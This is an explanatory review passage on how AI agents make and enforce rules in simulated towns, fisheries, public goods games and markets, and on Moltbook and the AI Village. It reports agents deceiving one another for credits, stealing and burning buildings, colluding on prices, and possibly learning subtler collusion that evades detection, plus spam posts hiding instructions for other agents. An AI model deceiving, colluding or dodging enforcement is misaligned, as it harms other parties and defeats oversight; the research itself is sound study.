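Emergence World, which the start-up Emergence AI released in May 2026, lets agents write their own rules, whereas people wrote the rules in Vaid's experiments. Each of its towns has ten agents with assigned roles, such as scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist. Agents constantly lose energy and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn mainly by persuading the others that they have achieved something.

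Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of AI agents for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth had two or three agents from each of those four models. All five towns started with the same five-article constitution and the same bans on theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software still gave agents tools to punch, steal and burn buildings. Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70% of the agents supported it.

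| Town | Deaths | Crimes | Proposals | Support in votes | Articles added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10, within 4 days | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 7 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |

The crime counts come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. For the mixed town, a table in the paper adds up to 237 crimes instead of 352. The number of proposals and the levels of support come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Gizmodo describes the levels of support as shares of proposals passed, but the paper defines them as shares of votes.

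Crime doesn't explain which towns survived in the simulation described in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). Gemini's agents committed about 4.6 crimes each per day for 15 days, and none of them died. Grok's agents, whose crimes and extinction lead the article, committed crimes at about the same rate, or somewhat faster if some died early. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly broke a law, but they all died because they neglected their own energy. They also ignored the constitution, which made voting compulsory.

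The Claude town passed the most laws. On the first day its agents approved twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity, a requirement that public research claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. The agents cast 332 votes during the run, an average of 5.7 per proposal, and 98% were in support. Akkil and colleagues suggest this means the agents were approving proposals almost automatically. The voting procedure may have inflated the level of support, because a proposal passed as soon as it had the backing of its author and six others, so up to three opponents might never have voted.

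It is hard to say how much of this the agents came up with on their own. The resource strategist proposed the inactivity tax, but its instructions told it to push for taxes and said that "the economy should punish inaction". The instructions also encouraged some of the violence. They told every agent that punching and intimidation would raise its influence, though they also said that physical violence was a crime. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict". But all the towns used the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why Claude's agents committed no crimes and Gemini's committed hundreds.

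Claude's agents were not especially honest either. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the town's financial records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. A lie sent to five neighbours counts as five cases, so the number of separate lies was lower.

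The same models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town. For Gemini agents the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%, which was three acts by one agent, Kade. Kade had watched a Gemini agent called Flora burn down its home twice, and then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

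Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Grok's case may have a simpler explanation. Its agents tended to hit back when punched, and fewer agents in the mixed town threw the first punch. Kade's thefts were also retaliation by a victim, not punishment in Hadfield's sense. With two or three agents per model and one published run per town, a single feud can change the totals. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and says the broad pattern held but the exact numbers varied.

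Agents could report crimes at the town's police station, but reports had no effect and no crime led to punishment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) explains that the designers wanted to see whether agents would obey shared rules without enforcement. The experiment therefore can't show whether a working police force would have saved Grok's town. Agents could still vote to expel a member, and one called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

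Gizmodo notes that Emergence AI sells the kind of safety system its announcement recommends. The company has published its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts.

### Laws that enforce themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tests the opposite arrangement, in which every law that passes takes effect automatically. The experiment, called GovSim-SelfGovern, adds law-making to GovSim's fishery. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round to survive. The number of fish changes according to

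S<sub>t+1</sub> = min(C<sub>t+1</sub>, 2 × max(0, S<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>))

Here S<sub>t</sub> is the stock at the start of round *t*, H<sub>t</sub> is the total catch, and C<sub>t+1</sub> is the most fish the lake can hold in the next round. After the catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. In a full lake of 100, the agents can take 50 every round forever, because the other 50 double back to 100. If they take 60 each round, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, which is too few for a third catch of 60.

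Rehm compared three lakes. The first lake's limit stays at 100 fish, which is plenty for five agents that need 35 a round, or seven each. In the second, the limit falls to 65, which supports a catch of 32.5 a round. Five agents can just survive there if they save fish from the early rounds. In the third, the limit falls to 56, which supports a catch of 28, exactly enough for four agents. If five agents each take seven from a stock of 56, the stock drops to 42 and then to 14, which is too few to feed them all in the third round.

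After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or permanently remove an agent from the fishery. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, and voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

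| Lake | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs, five with each of eight models. A group counts as surviving if it reaches the last round without anyone starving, even if it has expelled members.

The benefit under plenty is promising but uncertain. Rehm paired runs with the same model and starting conditions. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived, and in three only the group without them did. Taken alone, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, well above the usual 5% threshold. The 2.5% figure under fatal scarcity represents one run out of 40.

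The votes help explain the failures. Without extra help such as longer reasoning, the agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three lakes and passed about a quarter of them.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with no victim shown yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

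Exile laws of the last kind remove somebody only if a condition is later met, such as the stock falling below some level. Until then, the trial run removes nobody, so the ballot shows no victim. To test whether this was why these laws passed more often, Rehm took one law from a run and changed when it would apply. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named a victim who would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred.

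The voters understood what they were voting for. In the deferred case, two-thirds of them mentioned the removal in their written reasons. When they were shown the full program instead of the summary, approval of the two versions fell to 4% and 35%, which is still a wide gap.

The two ballots differ in timing and in whether they name someone, so Rehm tested the two factors separately. Naming the future victim of the deferred law cut approval from 55% to 33%, and nearly all of the drop came from voters who learned that they were the victim. An immediate removal that named no one still got only 15%, so delay has a large effect by itself.

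Agents' willingness to leave was also easy to change. Under fatal scarcity, they approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Results this sensitive to wording are weak evidence of any settled attitude to sacrifice, and the models' developers or users could probably push the votes in either direction.

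### Which laws fail

Agents in these experiments make rules readily, except for GPT-5-mini, which failed to vote. They adopt conventions that disadvantage nobody and, fairly often, catch limits that slightly reduce everyone's catch. They seldom pass a law that immediately takes everything from an identified member. The Claude town's inactivity tax fits this pattern, because it fell on whoever was later found to be idle, and no voter knew in advance who would pay.

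Rejecting exile isn't necessarily a fault, since human legal traditions also distrust laws aimed at named individuals, which fail Hadfield's test of generality. When Rehm told voters that removal required a proven violation and a prior warning, approval of exiling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Many exile laws would also have removed more agents than necessary. Four agents could live on the smallest lake if they acted in time, yet 91 of the 118 laws that named victims there would have removed at least two. Only one of those 91 passed, and that group reached the end without anyone starving.

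Groups with savings could also survive without expelling anyone. When Rehm gave the agents a shared fund worth 100 fish, survival under fatal scarcity rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Survival rose to the same rate when the models could reason for longer before acting, but every successful group had removed somebody. When one agent could pass laws alone, every proposed exile law passed, but survival rose only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. That agent also passed fewer laws than a majority did, so the poor result may reflect too little law-making as well as bad decisions.

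The preference for laws with no visible victim is more worrying for people, who would have no vote. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved a deferred exile about as often as a matching harmless law. If agents judged laws about humans the same way, they might reject an open attack on a particular person but pass a general rule that later ruined many. None of these experiments included a law that affected outsiders, so this is only a possibility.

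The fishery also leaves out the second-order free-rider problem, because its software carries out every law at no cost to any agent.

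## Does punishment change how AI agents behave?

When no software enforces the law automatically, someone has to punish offenders, usually at some loss to themselves, and the punishment has to change how offenders or onlookers behave. People generally do punish offenders, and it generally works. With AI agents, the outcome has depended on the goal experimenters gave them, what the agents could see of past penalties, and whether the penalty exceeded the gain from breaking the rule.

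### Agents that learned to punish

An early experiment used much simpler agents than today's. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks that began by acting at random and learned by trial and error which actions earned points. Eight agents at a time moved around a simulated field and ate berries worth four points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only one point per berry.

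Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after they ate it. The researchers then made the pink berry taboo. Eating one marked an agent with a colour that the others could see but it could not. Any agent could zap another, which took 35 points from the target. The attacker lost 20 points for zapping an innocent agent and gained 15 for zapping a marked one. The agents first learned to leave innocent agents alone, then to punish marked ones, and only then to avoid the berry.

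In a third version, a harmless berry was also taboo. This "silly rule" caused more offences early in training, so the agents got more practice at punishing. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skills whatever the rule, and the extra practice helped the group learn to avoid the poison faster. In the middle of training, groups with both taboos temporarily earned more than groups with only the poison taboo. The researchers compared ten stretches of training, and two showed a clear benefit after correction for the number of comparisons.

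These agents had two advantages over the language models in later experiments. The researchers rewarded them for each correct punishment, which removed the second-order free-rider problem. Every loss of points also adjusted the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fining a language model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so the model can respond only to what is in its instructions, its notes or the record of past events.

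### Do language models pay to punish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would enforce a norm at their own expense. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group in which nobody could. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In a group of seven, an agent therefore got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed.

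Members of the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or fining others. Each token spent paid for either a reward of one token or a fine of three.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | Near 0% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
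| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same structure. The figures for group choice and low contributions are from its last rounds. Llama agents contributed as much as people did and nearly always joined the sanctioning group, but they hardly punished anyone. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the reverse.

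The cooperative models had no free-riders to punish, so punishing free-riders was not how they kept cooperation going. The possibility of a fine may have been enough, or these models may have contributed generously for other reasons. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because each agent chose its own group, and agents inclined to cooperate may also be inclined to join the group with sanctions. Agents running o3-mini at its medium setting always joined that group and punished fairly often, yet their contributions stayed at roughly half of the maximum.

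The o1 and o3-mini models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning made cooperation worse. In a group without sanctions, for example, an o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else about how OpenAI trained them could explain the difference. Two of the five rows also rest on a single run. Within o3-mini, more reasoning went with a higher average contribution, although the share of very low contributions rose too. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

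### The same game with and without punishment

The simplest way to measure the effect of punishment is to have agents play the same game with and without it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) did this with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The game had the same payoffs as the worked example in the first section, including the option to spend one token to remove three from another player.

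The option to punish raised people's average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

At three of the six model sizes, the agents also tended to punish the wrong players, giving more punishment to those that contributed more. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Some people also punish cooperators, partly as revenge on those who punished them, but the models showed almost no sign of retaliation. Teo treats the results on targeting as provisional because they changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt. The software also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the agents probably tried to punish more often than was recorded.

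Teo's explanation is that a model recognises the type of game, retrieves a typical way of playing it, and sticks to that. "Level-k" in the title refers to how many steps a player takes in reasoning about what others will do. The results of the game without punishment fit this explanation. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round as they learned how others behaved, while the models' stayed flat or rose.

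Punishment may have failed for a simpler reason. The contribution prompts printed in Teo's appendix do not mention a punishment stage, and the sample history lists contributions and earnings but no fines. If agents in the punishment game saw only this, they could hardly connect a loss with having contributed too little. The largest model did adjust when the prompt stated what the other players would contribute, giving about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from them, which is close to how people respond.

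### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment over a longer period and gave agents more ways to misbehave. They rebuilt Emergence World, the simulated town of ten agents, and ran it 79 times in four studies. They registered their hypotheses and methods before each study's main runs. Every agent used a Grok model, because the town of Grok agents had the worst outcome in the original experiment.

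Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, a shared record in which every action is a signed entry. All three designed the system of rules that decides which entries are valid. Registering the studies and publishing the code and every run reduces the effect of this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

The first two studies included eight runs with full prevention, in which software refused any attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or burn a building. The agents made 124 attempts but committed no crimes, because a refused action has no effect. One of the eight towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. When the software instead allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made no meaningful difference.

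Deterrence did much worse. In the second study, agents could report crimes at a police station. If a report was proven, the offender lost influence, which determined its pay for work. The five towns without enforcement had 191 crimes in total, compared with 267 in the five that relied on witnesses and 260 in the five that used the shared record. Few victims went to the station, so most offenders faced no penalty.

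In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, which made it a fairer test of deterrence. Each column below shows totals for five runs of two game days each.

| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the shared record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |

Anchor, an agent whose profile told it to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in this study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Half the time, a sanctioned offender committed another crime within one turn (one game hour). Anchor committed a crime about every two game hours on average, so a sanction apparently didn't delay its next crime. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was told to create. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported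 them.

Even an agent that cared about the penalty had reason to continue, because the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from one act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes. With the shared record, which made proof certain, the expected penalty was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. With witnesses, who could prove 48.6% of intimidation reports, it was about 34. The expected penalty would have exceeded the gain only if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes with the shared record, or more than 78% with witnesses.

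The study is therefore weak evidence that sanctions fail on AI agents in general. It mostly tested too small a penalty on one agent that was instructed to fight. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, as research on human deterrence would predict, but the numbers are small. Their prompts told them that a reported crime "is always proven", so the announcement may have mattered as much as the proof.

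Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), trading agents could pay to punish cheats, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than punishment. But they also cite one study in which simulated crime fell when agents believed that punishments were more severe, and another in which costly punishment helped groups of agents built on one model to keep cooperating.

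### When the enforcer is dishonest

The fourth study split the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform and included Anchor. When the host was honest, no agent committed a crime. In five runs with a dishonest host, Anchor committed 71 crimes and none of the 42 complaints succeeded. All 55 false accusations against the other organisations' agents led to punishment. When each organisation checked the shared record for itself, the same dishonesty led to no crimes or false convictions.

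The researchers scripted the host's dishonesty and expected these results, which mainly confirm that the software worked as designed. They didn't know how the agents would react, but they expected the victims to stop reporting crimes or strike back. Instead, complaints from the two honest organisations rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Their agents tried to attack the host's agents about as rarely as under an honest host, and nobody proposed expelling a member of the host's organisation.

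Two game days may be too short for distrust to develop. But if agents generally behave like this, a captured enforcement institution could last longer among them than among people, who tend to avoid a court they know is corrupt.

### Fines that reduced collusion

The strongest evidence that sanctions can work comes from a simulated market in *Institutional AI*. Two firms, each run by a language model, decided every round how much of each of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose, which economists call *Cournot competition*. The firms could collude without communicating if each left one product to the other and charged more for its own.

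The researchers compared a market without rules, one with a written ban on collusion, and one with penalties. They ran each market 90 times, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market, compared with what ordinary competition would produce.

| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
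| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban changed little overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This is surprising because in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* a simple instruction brought prices down almost to cost. The two experiments used different markets, and the ban in the Cournot market included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, which may have weakened the ban's effect.

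In the market with penalties, a program checked for signs of collusion and applied a published schedule of sanctions, which the researchers call a governance graph. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies.

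*Institutional AI* gives a condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The simulated town failed the same test, because 69 is less than 80. The firms' instructions also told them to maximise long-run profit, so a fine reduced what they were pursuing, whereas Anchor's sanctions did not.

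Advice, rather than the fines, may have produced part of the improvement. Every round, each firm in this market received a notice with its status, any penalties so far and advice on how to recover, which included making both products. No market had the notices without the fines, so their effects can't be separated. The program also looked for some of the patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could have learned to avoid those patterns and kept prices high in some other way. Total profits did fall by 16%, but that figure includes the fines.

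### Why agents may respond differently from people

A person usually remembers a heavy fine and wants to avoid another, but a penalty can directly influence an AI agent only while the agent's designers keep it in the text the agent reads. The firms in the Cournot market saw up to 30 rounds of history, kept their own notes and read a regular reminder of their fines, while the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* saw five rounds.

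For punishment to work, the agent must also be pursuing what the penalty takes away. Experimenters decide this when they write the prompt, and they choose differently. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tells each player in a public goods game with punishment that its sole objective is to maximise its own score. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used similar rules but deliberately gave their agents no goal. Free-riding is better evidence of a model's own tendencies in the second game, because agents in the first could simply be following instructions. This makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

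Training probably influences both how much agents contribute and how willing they are to punish. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start than versions without this training. Developers also train models to be helpful and polite, which might explain why so many models preferred rewards to fines. Such agents would need less policing but might be poor at enforcing rules. A group of them could cooperate well until somebody introduced a free-rider that didn't respond to rewards.

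These explanations would be fairly easy to test in the simulated town. Researchers could tell Anchor to seek influence instead of conflict, raise the penalty well above the gain, and keep everything else the same. If Anchor still offended at the same rate, that would be much better evidence that AI agents don't respond to sanctions as people do.

### If agents learned from sanctions

Today's agents could become more like Köster and colleagues' agents if developers used penalties as training data. *Institutional AI* proposes this and calls it *Reinforcement Learning through Institutional Feedback*. In one version, training would reward a firm's agent for its profit minus its fines. The penalties would then change the weights, so the agent could behave differently even when its instructions didn't mention fines. Every copy made from the new weights would inherit the change, whereas each person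 usually has to learn from their own punishment or from watching someone else's.

Training would teach agents to avoid penalties, which isn't quite the same as obeying the rule. Suppose collusion adds 100 to a firm's profit each round and the fine is 300. If the program detects half of all collusion, the expected fine is 150, so training favours honest competition. If an agent finds a subtler method that the program detects only a fifth of the time, the expected fine is 60, so training favours the subtler method. Better enforcement would then require finding new methods of collusion faster than the agents do.

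Agents would also learn bad rules. Agents in the berry experiment learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one, because eating either one brought the same punishment. If agents had learned from the dishonest host's 55 false convictions, they might have learned to avoid or appease the host's organisation.

Whether agents kept what they learned from punishment would depend on their owners. A company whose agent had become less profitable after training on fines could restore an older copy. It would have little reason to do so if it had to pay the fines itself and the older copy kept incurring them.

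## What do AI agents already do together outside experiments?

Outside experiments, AI agents post messages to one another, use tools that other agents wrote, and have begun to shop for their owners. People and platforms still enforce nearly all the rules. As of late 2026, researchers have found no lasting arrangement in which agents decide what counts as a breach and punish it. The nearest cases are pricing programs at German petrol stations, which may punish price cuts, and a few hundred complaints about spam on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

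### Two precedents from simpler software

In a joint report, the two US market regulators traced the Flash Crash of May 2010 to a fund that was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster, even though each program was doing what its owner had set it to do.

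Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The exchanges therefore did the enforcing, and the pause worked only because the futures exchange had written a rule for it in advance.

The German case is closer to enforcement by software. Pricing programs became widely available to petrol stations there in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used them, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They estimated the 28% rise in margins mentioned earlier, which appeared in areas with two stations only when both had adopted the software.

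That suggests the programs' reactions to each other kept prices high, as in the simulated markets where sellers learned to collude. If so, each program was enforcing a high price on the other. But nobody tested this by making a real station undercut its rival, so the evidence that the programs punished price cuts is indirect. The owners also chose the software, could have switched it off, and kept the profit.

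### Companies and payments

Most AI agents in use today seldom interact with unfamiliar agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation owns all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The researchers consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. By mid-2026, these businesses mainly used agents for internal work that staff could check, or limited customer-facing agents to narrow tasks.

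Agents have rarely been connected on purpose, though coding products do start extra agents to split up a task. Two employees' assistants may also interact through a shared calendar. A customer-service system may pass a question from one agent to another, but often only one is active at a time. The company that owns the agents sets the rules and can switch off any agent, so it has little need for agents that police one another.

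Agents that make payments deal more with businesses outside the company. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia, where some customers of two banks can authorise an agent to complete a purchase. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. The agent usually buys from an ordinary business, and banks and card companies decide whether the payment goes through.

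Prominent companies support standards for direct trade between agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists Coinbase, Google, Visa and Stripe among the supporters of x402, a protocol for very small payments between agents. Google released A2A, a standard for agents to find and message each other, in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. Another standard, MCP, connects agents to tools and data. Corporate support is a poor measure of how much agents trade, because a company can support a standard and hardly use it.

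Use of the underlying software is easier to show. OpenClaw, the open-source program that runs most Moltbook agents, had over two million monthly users in early 2026. Its public registry had received more than 10,700 "skills", add-ons that any agent can install. In one attack, criminals planted 1,184 malicious skills. An agent that installs one can complain only to the people who run the registry, because there is no shared authority.

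### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht and his AI agent built Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes how agents register with an access key, join topic communities, vote on posts and collect points called karma.

Within five days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could connect them to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Most agents did little or nothing. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments made by 181,585 agents up to mid-June. Only 30,076 of these agents ran on a regular schedule and had posted or commented at least ten times.

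Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that agents founded a religion called "crustafarianism", negotiated a car purchase and set up a community for reporting the site's bugs. But people had faked many of the posts that spread most widely on X, some apparently to advertise commercial services. Ruan reports that agents succeeded 6.7% of the time when they tried to complete tasks together.

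It is hard to call this a society, because few of the agents dealt with each other repeatedly. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 65.6% of posts in the first month received no comments. Only 2.9% of the pairs that interacted commented on each other's posts, and 0.5% of comments answered another reply.

### How much people steered the agents

Each agent's owner writes files that set out its beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore compares the agents to programmable personas, though some owners leave them a lot of freedom. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints a cautious set of instructions that tells the agent to avoid controversial positions and to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent that followed those instructions would hardly ever enforce a norm.

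Owners also keep intervening. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents, and about 94% had changed their agent's set-up. One owner they interviewed broadened his agent's subject from food affordability to finance after noticing that the agent was "always responding to the same stuff". Owners of less distinctive agents may intervene less.

Activity on the site peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, which *The Moltbook Files* (2026) treats as a sign that people often trigger the posts. But agents running on laptops that sleep at night would produce a similar pattern.

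Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents' posts matched the agents' public descriptions of their interests barely more often than chance. They set a threshold that 5% of randomly matched pairs would pass, and 5.8% of real posts passed. This seems to suggest that owners had little influence over the posts, but a public description may leave out most of an owner's private instructions, so the result doesn't show that agents escaped their owners' control.

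### Spam, complaints and moderators

The best test of norms on Moltbook was a flood of spam. Agents could create tokens by posting a short command under a protocol called mbc-20, and these commands made up 57.2% of all posts in the first month. On 9 February, agents posted 356,389 of them, which was 96% of that day's posts.

Feng and colleagues looked for reactions in communities unrelated to tokens. They found 886 distinct posts discussing the protocol, 305 of them complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached. Those complaints resemble the third-party criticism in Hadfield's account of norms and are the best evidence of shared disapproval among agents outside an experiment.

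The complaints were very weak as punishment. About 600,000 token posts appeared that month, roughly 2,000 for every complaint. An account that only posts commands loses nothing when others criticise it, and Feng and colleagues don't show that the complaints reduced the spam. Language models were also trained on many human complaints about spam, so an agent may write one without expecting anything of other agents.

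The same study reports that 68.8% of the larger communities had recognisable norms, but this mostly means that similar posts kept recurring. A language model judged each group of posts from ten examples. Without evidence that members objected to other kinds of post, many of these patterns could be habits rather than norms.

Votes are another possible sanction, since agents use them to reward posts. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents post more after a success, based on the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. That share is likely to be large for any agent whose most popular post came early, so it is weak evidence that votes changed behaviour.

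The site itself had more power. Schlicht gave most of its control to an AI assistant, according to The Statesman's *‘Social Network’ for AI agents*, so an agent may have done much of the moderating, but on behalf of the site's owner.

The moderation had gaps. People got around the checks meant to keep humans out and ran large spam campaigns, some of which hid instructions for other agents in their posts. The threat of removal influenced some owners. One told Lai and colleagues that he "didn't really care too much" what his agent wrote, provided it earned karma and the site did not flag it as spam. In his case the sanction worked because the human owner wanted to keep the account.

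Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026 and moved Moltbook's team into its AI division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) finds no visible change in posting around that date. The site is still running, but its regular agents became more repetitive. On a scale where 0 means identical text and 0.89 is typical of two unrelated Reddit posts, posts by the same long-running agent within a week differed by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. The figure for agents fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. Agents also became slightly more like one another, but this trend was much weaker, so convergence on a shared standard does not explain most of the narrowing.

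### Agents that build their own meeting places

AI Digest, a project of the organisation Sage, runs a much smaller group called the AI Village. Its agents use some of the most capable models and have internet access, a shared environment and memory that persists between tasks. The village has been running for more than a year.

When Sage asked these agents to contact agents elsewhere, they created a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with files that other programs could read to find them. They wrote conventions for making contact and revised them when outside agents had trouble. They also registered in directories that other agents used.

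The Village's agents did more than settle on the same letter in a laboratory game, because they wrote rules that strangers could use. But an outside agent that ignores these conventions just fails to make contact, and nobody has reported the Village's agents punishing one for doing so. Sage still sets the Village agents' tasks and can stop them.

Agents are also writing more of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach tools. The share of servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The AI authors are mostly coding agents, presumably working for people, so this shows that agents shape each other's surroundings but doesn't show that they govern each other.

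| Case | Furthest step reached | Who enforces the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share trading in 2010 | Economy | Exchanges and regulators |
| German petrol stations | Possibly a norm | Possibly the pricing programs |
| Agents inside companies | Interaction | The company that owns them |
| Card payments by agents | Economy | Banks, card companies and courts |
| Moltbook | Weak norms | The site's owner, partly through an AI assistant |
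| AI Village | Interaction, with some conventions | Sage |
| OpenClaw's skill registry | Exchange of tools | The people who run the registry |

In none of these cases have agents reached the fourth step, running their own enforcement institution. A register of cheats would need trustworthy records, and Reid and colleagues say that no reputation system in use can both resist agents that use many false identities and correct for agents' tendency to pass on more praise than criticism.

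Ruan reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. He checked the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs, and found evidence for at most 19% of them. Most of this was technical equipment, and he found almost no active governance. The exact percentage deserves little weight because it depends on yes-or-no judgements and on a theory designed for human societies.

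### What changes in open settings

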